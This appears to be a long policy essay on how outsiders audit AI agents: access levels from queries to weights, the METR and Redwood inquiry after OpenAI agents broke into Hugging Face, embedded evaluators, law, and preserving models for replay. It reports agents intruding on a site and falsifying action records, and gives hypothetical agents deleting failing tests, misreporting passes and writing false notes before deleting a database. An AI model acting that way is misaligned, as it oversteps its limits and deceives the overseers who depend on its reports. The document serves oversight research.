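The agent's design also suits the existing tools. It is a transformer with 15 million weights, and each of its main inputs covers a three-by-three block of map squares, so an investigator could patch one area at a time. Two more inputs record changes in the opponent's total army and territory, which both players can see on a scoreboard. The agent has no recurrent state, but its input includes a record of earlier sightings, such as the enemy general's position.

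Straka and colleagues found an attention head that tracks the enemy general while it is hidden, but they did not test whether the agent uses that head. The most informative test would use games in which the agent has never seen the general, because the network then has to infer a position that is missing from its input. The agent appeared only in 2026, so the lack of outside studies means little so far. If there are still none in a few years, cost and access will not be good explanations.

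| Agent | Game | Stated strength | Available to outsiders | Known study of internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI-star | StarCraft II, Zerg only | Master or Grandmaster | Six trained models and code | None found |
| TStarBot-X | StarCraft II, Zerg only | Won 35 of 36 games against expert players | Trained model and code | None known |
| Nexto | Rocket League | Top 0.12% one against one | Trained model and code | Unclear |
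| Straka and colleagues' agent | Generals.io | Beat the two strongest players | Training code and simulator | By its makers, without a causal test |
| VPT | Minecraft | Below champion level | Trained model | By outsiders, with causal interventions |

### An experiment that would help to settle it

A funder could pay a team to attempt a causal intervention on DI-star to find out whether it was neglected or is too hard to study. The named variants Abathur and Zagara would be useful opponents because Abathur usually builds a Spire, the structure that allows mutalisks, while Zagara usually attacks with roaches. The team would collect games in which DI-star's scout sees a Spire and dies, and similar games in which the scout sees only preparations for roaches. A minute after the scouting, with neither base in view, the team would record the probability that DI-star builds defences against aircraft.

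The team would then copy the LSTM state from a Spire game into a roach game. If that raised the probability, the team would change the state only along the Spire's direction, using random directions as a control, as in the Sokoban experiments. The state is fairly small, with a size of 384 according to Ma and colleagues, compared with 4,096 for OpenAI Five. The team would also have to check that DI-star's input doesn't already list the enemy buildings it has seen, because if it does, the network wouldn't need to remember them.

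Jenner spent three to four months working full-time on the Leela study, with no previous interpretability experience. A StarCraft study would take longer, mainly because the software is old and finding matching games takes work. A year for two people is a reasonable guess, and the computing costs would be small.

If the team succeeded with existing methods, lack of demand would be a better explanation than difficulty for the years in which nobody tried. If a capable team failed, that would support the difficulty explanation. An open call for proposals would be more informative than a direct commission, because the number of good applications would show how many researchers are interested once money is available.

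None of this would reveal how many people would have studied AlphaStar. For that, DeepMind would have to release the weights.

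## What outside auditors of frontier agents are allowed to examine

The leading AI agents of 2026 are language models that carry out long tasks by writing commands, running programs and reading the results. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models closed, as the makers of AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and GT Sophy did. This time there is plenty of demand for outside study, because auditors want to know whether an agent deceives its users or works around its developers' controls. Both companies have promised to give some auditors access, but how deeply they can probe an agent depends on what the company agrees to share.

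In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and read outputs. Later work builds on this argument. White-box access, which means permission to inspect the weights or internal activity, lets auditors attack the model more effectively, interpret it in more detail and train it further. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to material about how the company built the model, such as its training data, code and internal test results.

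### A ladder of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-, grey- and white-box access as three levels, each including the one below. Five such levels fit agents better. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program. The agent fails, deletes the test that exposed the fault, and reports that all tests pass.

1. Queries: the auditor gives the agent similar tasks and counts how often it does this. Varying the tasks reveals some of the conditions that matter, but only those the auditor thinks of. An agent that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in real work.
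2. Logs and reasoning traces: a log is a record of what the agent did in actual use. A reasoning trace, or raw chain of thought, is the text a model writes for itself before it acts. The auditor can find out whether the agent has deleted tests in real work and whether it wrote that it was hiding a failure. The trace may leave out the reason that mattered.
3. Activations (the network's internal activity): the auditor trains a probe classifier on statements known to be true or false, then applies it to the agent's report. This might detect a lie that the reasoning trace doesn't mention.
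4. Weights: the auditor can run the network and change its activity. If weakening the signal found by the classifier stops the false reports, the signal probably helps to cause them. The auditor can also use the network's gradients to search for inputs that trigger the behaviour.
5. Fine-tuning: the auditor trains the model a little further. If a short period of training brings back a dangerous skill that the model had refused to use, its safety training had hidden the skill without removing it.

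Auditors who have only queries and logs can work mostly at depth 1 on the scale used for the game agents. Access to activations allows work at depth 3, and access to weights allows depth 4. The order isn't strict, because a company can offer fine-tuning or causal interventions as a service without releasing the weights.

To explain how the agent learned to delete tests, auditors need outside-the-box access, because none of the five rungs is enough. The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wants investigators of serious incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

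*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. Black-box access works on models of any design and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. It also tests the system's actual behaviour, whereas an account of the internals can be wrong.

### What deeper access adds

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the benefit of each kind of access. They trained small neural networks to do the auditor's job and varied three resources: the level of access ℓ, the number of queries n, and the auditor network's size p, which represents computing power. For every combination they tried several designs of auditor network and kept the best result:

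P(ℓ, n, p) = best score among the designs tried.

If two combinations have the same P, an auditor can use either one. For example, an auditor who is denied access to activations might do equally well with more queries. P is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with those resources, because a better design might exist.

How much an auditor gains from access to a model's internals, compared with extra queries or a larger auditor network, depends on the question. One task was to estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. Extra queries and a larger auditor network helped more than access to internals, as one would expect for a question about average outputs. In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Access to internals was decisive there, and access to the early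 layers helped most.

The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Auditors first received the text of the reply, then the word probabilities, and then the activity of one hidden layer at a time, beginning with the layer nearest the output. Only the first of these hidden layers made a large difference. On kinds of lies missing from the auditors' training, more access did not always help, but a larger auditor network did.

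If this holds for closed models, a company could give auditors much of what they need to detect lies without sharing any weights. But the experiment classified single replies, and an agent may mislead its user over hours of work. A language model can also have a problem that nobody knows to look for. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while a team limited to queries failed.

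### What METR and Redwood could see

The most detailed public account of an auditor's access to frontier agents comes from an investigation at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they received:

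- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, with the raw reasoning
- a copy of the message board that the agents had used, with more than 70,000 messages and files
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers
- free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to be involved, at an estimated value of $400,000

The investigators worked mainly from transcripts because they could not query the model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. For that model, the investigators were in much the same position as someone with AlphaStar's replays, although the transcripts also included the agents' written reasoning.

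The auditors could use the agents' reasoning to describe the motives the agents stated, which no StarCraft replay contains. They could not change the model's activity, or even run it again with different instructions, to test whether those motives caused the behaviour. The agreed scope covered seven questions and excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

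Investigators who rely on logs also depend on how the company selects them. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limitations of this set, OpenAI added a set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check for gaps, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages and searched the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

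The agents had also falsified records of actions in at least 96 transcripts, apparently as small experiments. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do much of the reading. Those agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. METR acknowledges that it could not rule out deception by the analysis agents either.

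OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's published report. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR took no payment and writes that, except where the report says so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

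### From testing models to working inside companies

Outside testing used to concentrate on models that were nearly ready for release. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company said it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes, METR and others. Outside assessors of o3 received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the versions OpenAI was considering for launch. OpenAI did not mention activations or weights in its answer. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is part of the government, but it tests models by agreement with the companies.

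For a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers, and interviewed staff. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company shared its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. The companies decided which of that non-public information METR could publish.

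Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), its paper on outside testing, argues that tests of a finished model come too late. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some risks depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model. Apollo also points out that models may recognise when they are being tested.

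In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise, but the arrangements that followed differ considerably.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive employee-level access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public, but it can't veto METR's findings about risk.

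It is less clear how far METR can examine the models' internals. NDTV reports that model architecture is off limits, along with customer data and legally privileged information. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports instead that Anthropic can have these three kinds of information removed from METR's publications. The difference matters because an investigator who doesn't know the architecture would struggle to decide which activations to patch. Neither account mentions weights or activations.

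Anthropic gives METR more access than its other outside evaluators. The company has three levels of access, and METR is on the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is on the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's shared resources include model checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A checkpoint file contains a model's weights, but UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes Apollo's access as sending queries to checkpoints. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which METR may sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning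 run, and so read their outputs. Both organisations can therefore follow a model's behaviour through training, but nothing in the terms lets them examine the network's internals.

Six Apollo Research staff members have four months to examine the four subjects listed in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), including whether training rewards attempts to subvert the developers' controls and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. UA.News reports that Apollo can examine training runs with the available reasoning traces and rewards. With these, Apollo may not need to examine the models' activations to find training tasks that rewarded bad behaviour.

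Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of an agreement's terms. From early December, Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults. It gets many transcripts and the raw reasoning from a handful of models, at least one of them internal. It may not publish results about internal-only models, but OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the full findings. Transluce says its access isn't "employee-like", but it can ask for more and will report publicly what OpenAI approved and refused.

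The exception is Goodfire, whose interpretability researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but the results are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. As with AlphaZero, the people with the deepest access are working closely with the model's maker, and it is uncertain how much they can tell everyone else.

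Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor in OpenAI's programme can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The complaint is reasonable, since an engineer may be able to tell an auditor which of a thousand training runs to examine.

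### What the law requires

No law obliged the companies to agree to any of these arrangements. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, did not change this. Its signatories promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and publish. As OpenAI and Anthropic describe it, the pledge doesn't specify access to activations or weights.

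Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had binding power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can request access through an API, source code or other suitable technical means. That wording is broad enough to include activations and weights but names neither. A company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power belongs to the Commission, so a university laboratory can't use it to demand access. The EU's code of practice for these models also includes external evaluations, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes, but signing the code is voluntary.

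California's SB 53 is also binding, but it requires developers to report certain incidents rather than give auditors access to their models. Goyal and colleagues write that its definition of a "critical safety incident" was too narrow to cover the attack on Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI in November over its safety practices, which could let the state's lawyers obtain internal records.

| Arrangement | What outsiders receive | Activations or weights? | Required by law? |
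|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Transcripts with reasoning, messages, conversations with staff | None reported | No |
| UK AI Security Institute, as described by OpenAI in 2025 | Models to test before release | None reported | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, much as for the company's risk assessors | Not specified | No |
| Apollo, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | Queries to selected models, training or test records | None specified | No |
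| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Yes | No |
| White House accord | A promise of independent auditors or evaluators | Not specified | No |
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports to the state | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Technical access for the Commission and its experts | Possible, but not named | Yes |

### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Outsiders who can't get the weights of a closed language model can study an open one, as Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero instead of AlphaZero. Capable substitutes for closed language models are easier to find than substitutes for AlphaStar were. In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by about four months.

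Open models are good for developing auditing methods. Goyal and colleagues could vary an auditor's access from the reply text to the hidden layers only because they had every layer of the models they studied. Researchers can also make mistakes on an open model without endangering trade secrets, and others can repeat their experiments.

But these models are looser substitutes than Leela was. Leela's volunteers followed AlphaZero's published method, so there was some reason to expect similar networks. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish full training methods for their best models, and the makers of open models use their own. The four-month lag measures what the models can do. Two models with the same test scores may still have learned to behave differently when a task turns out to be impossible, because their developers rewarded different things.

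Even a faithful copy of AlphaZero would not settle questions about the original, because AlphaZero's training runs differed from one another. Lie detectors have a related problem within a single model. Liars' Bench, the collection of true and false replies that Goyal and colleagues used, showed that existing detectors consistently missed some kinds of lie. If a detector fails on a new kind of lie, auditors have little reason to trust it on a new model until someone has tested it there.

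An auditor can use an open model to show that a method works and to estimate how often it fails. To certify a closed model, the auditor has to run the method on that model.

### Theft, misuse and trade secrets

Companies have better reasons to protect a frontier agent than DeepMind had to protect AlphaStar. Someone who stole AlphaStar could have used it to cheat on the StarCraft II ladder. A thief with the weights of a frontier model could train away its refusals and use it for cyberattacks, and the company could not withdraw the copy. Each outside organisation that stores the weights gives thieves another target.

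Auditors can themselves be attacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The damage might have been much worse if METR had kept copies of unreleased models.

Even queries carry some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people with ordinary API access extracted training data, inferred features of a model's design or trained a competing model on its answers. Access to activations would reveal more. Anthropic also says that some safety-relevant information, such as details of its computing resources and training, is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

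Trade secrets are harder to assess from outside. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded staff might take proprietary information to competitors. The fear is plausible, since evaluators may work with several companies and METR has agreements with both. But evaluators may need the same information to judge a risk. A training method that encourages an agent to conceal its mistakes is both a trade secret and the main finding. The company also has an interest in hiding embarrassing results, so it shouldn't be the only judge of what counts as a secret. Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

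These objections are strong reasons not to send auditors copies of the weights, but weaker reasons not to let auditors run experiments on weights that stay where they are.

### Access without a copy of the weights

Under OpenAI's current security arrangements, the company vets Transluce's staff, who will then work on its premises using its devices and infrastructure. Reuters reports that the companies have also discussed having their employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Such rules make leaks less likely, but an employee may be less frank with an auditor while a colleague is watching.

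On-site work could in principle give auditors the deepest level of access, because an interpretability researcher using a company computer can patch activations without taking a copy of the weights. Goodfire's role shows that OpenAI lets outsiders work on model internals when it wants the results. Extending this access to an auditor such as METR would depend mostly on the company's willingness, although it would also require spare computing power and staff to explain the company's software.

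Remote tools could serve more researchers. The auditor writes an experiment, and the company checks the code, runs it on its own machines, and releases only the agreed results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three levels of access and suggests that privacy-preserving tools could make the highest level, white-box access, practical.

The amount of information that leaves can be very small. Suppose an auditor wants to run a lie detector on 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the relevant layer produces 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the raw activations would take

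10,000 × 1,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 164 gigabytes.

If the company runs the detector and returns one four-byte score per answer, the results take up 40 kilobytes, about four million times less. Patching experiments can return equally little data, since the result of each patch can be a single number measuring the change in the model's output. A determined thief could still hide information in the scores, which is one reason to check the code and limit the number of experiments.

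An auditor who runs experiments remotely has to trust that the company ran the right code on the right model. A dishonest company could substitute a better-behaved model, much like the developer in Goyal and colleagues' experiment who answered with the response to a different input. The auditor could check for this by including cases with known answers, or by having a colleague on site watch a random sample of the runs.

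Open-weight models would make this system more practical. An auditor could develop a lie detector on an open model, publish the code and error rates, and then ask OpenAI to retrain and test the detector on a closed model. OpenAI would be reviewing a finished experiment that other researchers had already criticised, and it could not easily claim that running the experiment would reveal the closed model's weights.

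## Keeping frontier agents and their environments runnable for later study

A company can run an auditor's experiment only on an agent that still works. Someone who wants to study an old StarCraft agent needs its weights, a little software and an old version of the game. For a frontier agent, the company has to keep the weights together with the software around the model (its prompts, tools and memory), the environment the agent acted in, and the records of what it did.

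### A bad decision halfway through a task

Suppose a company gives an agent a 400-step job moving its customer records to a new database. At step 200 the copying tool reports a time-out, but the agent writes "all records copied" in its notes. At step 230 it reads that note and deletes the old database, and several thousand customers' records are lost.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes how to find the step that decided the outcome. The investigator restores the agent's exact input at one step, lets it decide again, and runs the task forward many times. Suppose the records disappear in all 50 reruns from step 230, but in only 15 of 50 from step 200. The false note at step 200 was then the point of commitment, the last step at which a new decision could still have saved the records. Reruns from step 100 might save them just as often, but only because the agent would reach step 200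 again and make a new decision there. Shah checked the method on small artificial cases with known answers.

If the weights are gone, the investigator can read the log but can't rerun anything or examine what the network computed when the time-out arrived. Reading alone is unreliable. In a benchmark Shah cites, language models judging transcripts of failed tasks identified the responsible step only about 14% of the time. Reruns with a newer model would only show what the newer model does.

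The software matters because the model doesn't interact with the database directly. The software assembles each input from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the agent's notes and often a summary of earlier steps. If the log contains the full input for step 200, the investigator can repeat that step without the software. Continuing to step 201 requires the software to carry out the model's command and build the next input. If the log contains only commands and results, the investigator has to guess the input even for step 200.

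Without the old database, a rerun stalls as soon as the agent takes a sensible step, such as counting the records on both sides. The investigator can measure how often the agent writes the false note, but not how often the data would survive. Connecting the agent to today's database doesn't solve this. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a rerun on live, changed data tests something different from a rerun on saved responses.

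An investigator who has everything except the records can run the agent again, but it may never repeat its mistake. If the copying tool times out in one run in 100, and the agent then writes the false note one time in 20, the failure appears about once in 2,000 runs. Hosted models also vary from run to run, even on the setting meant to remove randomness, because rounding errors depend on how many requests the server processes together. Shah observed that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed repeated its runs exactly.

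Groups of agents need more detailed records. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a program that saves every model and tool response, identifies which responses depended on others, and stores them with the task and the settings needed to restart the system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a shared message board, so each was part of the others' environment.

### Codex and later retirements

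In March 2023, OpenAI gave researchers three days' notice before ending support for Codex, a widely used language model that writes computer code. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* reports that 96 preprints mentioned Codex in their abstracts, and describes this as an undercount. OpenAI told users to switch to GPT-3.5, which was worse at some tasks. If a Codex study repeated on GPT-3.5 gave a different result, researchers couldn't tell whether the change of model or a flaw in the original study was responsible.

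After criticism of its plan to shut down the Codex models, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access, but didn't make clear who qualified or how long the access would last. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists one of the models, code-davinci-002, twice, with shutdown dates of 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024. Researchers therefore seem to have gained about nine months because of the criticism. In 2025 OpenAI reused the name for a coding agent, so "Codex" alone no longer identifies a model.

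OpenAI now gives longer notice before shutting down a model, at least six months for its main models and at least three for specialised ones, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster shutdown. Models built for coding agents count as specialised. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire five of them, including GPT-5.2-Codex, and it shut them down in July.

Even with this notice, models often retire soon after the research that used them appears. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In 42% of cases, the model had retired before publication or was due to retire within two years of it. The share could rise, because some models in the count, such as GPT-4o, had no retirement date yet.

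*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models named in one study disappeared from their hosting service between early June and mid-August 2026. The study's raw outputs survived, but some models had failed in the original test, and the researchers could no longer determine whether the model, the hosting service, a time limit or their own software had caused the failures.

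A provider can also change a model without retiring it. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, cite a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to recognise prime numbers. Scores shifted by as much as 60% when OpenAI replaced the March 2023 versions with the June ones. Open weights solve this problem as long as someone keeps a copy.

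Governments can interrupt access to a model without notice. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic said this forced it to take both models offline for everyone, days after their release. When the ban ended weeks later, Fable 5 returned to the public, but Mythos 5 returned only to US organisations that the government had approved.

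### What developers promise to keep

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, makes the most explicit promise. The company will preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. When a model retires, Anthropic interviews it about its development and use and keeps the transcript with a written report. The company's reasons include research on past models, the possibility that models have interests of their own, and tests in which some models misbehaved when they faced replacement.

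| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before retirement | At least 60 days for public models | Six months for main models, three for specialised ones, as little as two weeks for previews | Date announced once the next stable version is out; some previews got one to three days |
| Promise to keep weights | Public models and those in significant internal use | No general promise known | None known |
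| Use by outsiders after retirement | Claude Opus 3 only | Dedicated capacity for some developers, by arrangement | None |

The short notice in Google's column is from November 11, 2025, when Google announced that preview models for video and images would shut down on the 12th and 14th. For stable models, Google Cloud blocks new access a month before the retirement date and ends all access after that date.

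In a post quoted in TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would keep GPT-4's weights on "a special hard drive" for future historians. He gave no date and didn't explain what the historians would be able to do with them.

Storing a model's weights is much cheaper than letting outsiders run the model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on one hard drive. Serving the same model to the public at any hour requires keeping expensive processors available. Anthropic calls preservation low-cost but says the cost of public access grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

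That is a good reason to stop offering an old model to everyone, but a weaker reason to refuse researchers. A company could load a retired model for a week, run experiments that outsiders have submitted, and return it to storage. Anthropic already offers something similar for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat service and, by request, to others through its API. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic makes no such promise for other models. In *Model deprecations*, it acknowledges that researchers lose access when models retire and says it hopes to reopen past models at some point.

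Weights can also survive where nobody can use them. OpenAI, for example, encrypted the weights of the main model in the Hugging Face attack. A promise like Anthropic's might not cover such a model, because an internal model can cause an incident during a test without ever reaching "significant internal use".

The promises also don't cover the software around the model. OpenAI scheduled its Assistants API, which many developers used to build agents, to shut down in August 2026. OpenAI's Agent Builder, stored prompts and testing platform were due to follow on 30 November. Google set 5 October as the last day of a preview agent it had introduced in May, with tools for running commands and searching the web. Anthropic's API, starting with its 21 October version, rejects requests that set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A researcher repeating an old experiment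 that set the temperature has to use an earlier version of the API or drop the setting.

Michaelov and colleagues warn that a model with identical weights can behave differently on new hardware or with new supporting software. To help detect such changes, a developer could store a few thousand inputs with the probabilities the model originally gave to each possible next word. Anyone who revived the model could run the same inputs and compare the results before trusting an experiment on it.

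### Why intermediate checkpoints matter

Researchers can study what a model learned from its released weights, but they need earlier versions to find out when it learned it. Raiman and colleagues could trace OpenAI Five's knowledge through training only because they had versions from the beginning through number 56,000. With the final version alone, they would have had one score for predicting the team's objectives and one for predicting the enemy's, and could not have discovered that the first peaked early while the second kept improving.

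For a frontier agent, checkpoints can help locate the training that caused a fault. Suppose the developer of the database agent kept 1,000 of them. The final model writes the false note in 30% of reruns from step 200, and the earliest competent checkpoint never does. The investigator tests the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Since

2¹⁰ = 1,024,

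about ten rounds narrow the change to the interval between two neighbouring checkpoints. The training tasks from that interval are the first ones to examine, if the developer kept a record of them.

This search assumes that the habit appeared once and stayed. A measure of threats became easier to read from AlphaZero's network during training and then harder again, so a cautious investigator would first test 20 or 30 evenly spaced checkpoints. If the developer had saved only one checkpoint in ten, the interval in which the habit could have appeared would contain ten times as much training.

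Saving all 1,000 checkpoints of a trillion-weight model takes 2 petabytes, or 100 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, which cost far less than the training run. Checkpoints for resuming training can be several times larger because they include the learning algorithm's own numbers, but an investigator rarely needs those. All 56,000 versions of OpenAI Five, with 159 million weights at four bytes each, would fill about 36 terabytes. Anthropic's commitment doesn't mention intermediate checkpoints.

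### Rules on record-keeping

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document training, testing and evaluation, keep the documentation current, and give it to the authorities on request. For systems it classes as high-risk, the Act also provides for automatic logs, which companies must keep for at least six months. California's SB 53 requires reports of certain incidents.

These rules produce only documents, so a developer could meet all of them and still delete its checkpoints, shut down the tools its agent used and keep no copy of the environment. Six months is also a short time to keep logs, since they may be gone by the time someone finds a fault a year later. Lawsuits may preserve more than AI laws do, because American courts generally expect the parties to keep relevant evidence. California's case against OpenAI could protect records and perhaps models, but only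 those relevant to the case.

### Recorded responses and simulated services

A company can save a snapshot of its own database before an agent starts work, but not of a search engine, a bank's payment system or a site such as Hugging Face, which belong to others and keep changing. StarCraft II is easier to preserve because the whole environment is one program, and DI-star's users can still download the game version the agent needs.

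Recorded responses are a partial substitute. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a program that saves the input and output each time an agent calls the model, uses a tool or chooses its next step. The program can later return the saved outputs for some of these calls while the others run live. In the database case, an investigator could replay the first 199 steps from the record and run the preserved model again at step 200. An investigator who also had the weights could patch the network's activity at that step.

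Chawla and Koul built the program to test repairs to an agent's code. They created six small incidents, such as a refund for the wrong amount, and replaced the language model with a fixed script. In all six, their tests rejected the faulty tool and accepted the repaired one. A version of the tests that replayed every response rejected both tools, because the repaired tool never ran. Recording added about 23 microseconds per call, while a call to a language model takes a few hundred milliseconds or more.

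The text also takes up little space. At four bytes per token, a transcript of 5 million tokens is 20 megabytes. The investigator doesn't need to store the network's internal activity, because the weights and the exact input are enough to recompute it, apart from small rounding differences.

Recorded responses cover only the requests that the agent originally made. If the agent makes a new request in a rerun, such as counting the customer records, the log contains no response to it. Chronicle stops with an error when the agent calls a replayed tool more or fewer times than before. Replay can also go wrong when a tool's output depends on something outside the saved input, such as the time of day. Any call that the developers forgot to mark runs live.

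Once a rerun departs from the record, the agent needs a simulated service, a program that imitates the original and can answer new requests. The investigator can check the simulation by sending it the recorded requests. If it reproduces 380 of 400 replies, the investigator can use the 20 mismatches to correct it, but new requests may still expose other errors. The agent may also recognise the simulation, so results from it are weaker evidence than results from the original environment.

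Detailed logs can contain private data, and a log of the database job would hold customers' names and addresses, and perhaps passwords. Chronicle removes sensitive values before it saves a record, but this can also remove evidence of the agent's mistakes. If the agent confused two account numbers and Chronicle replaced both with the same placeholder, the log would no longer show the mistake. Giving each number its own placeholder would keep the mistake visible, but the model would then read a slightly different input in any rerun.

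A company could instead keep the full log encrypted and let investigators read it on the company's premises. European data-protection law limits how long the company may keep personal data, so it would have to justify keeping the log for a study nobody has proposed yet.
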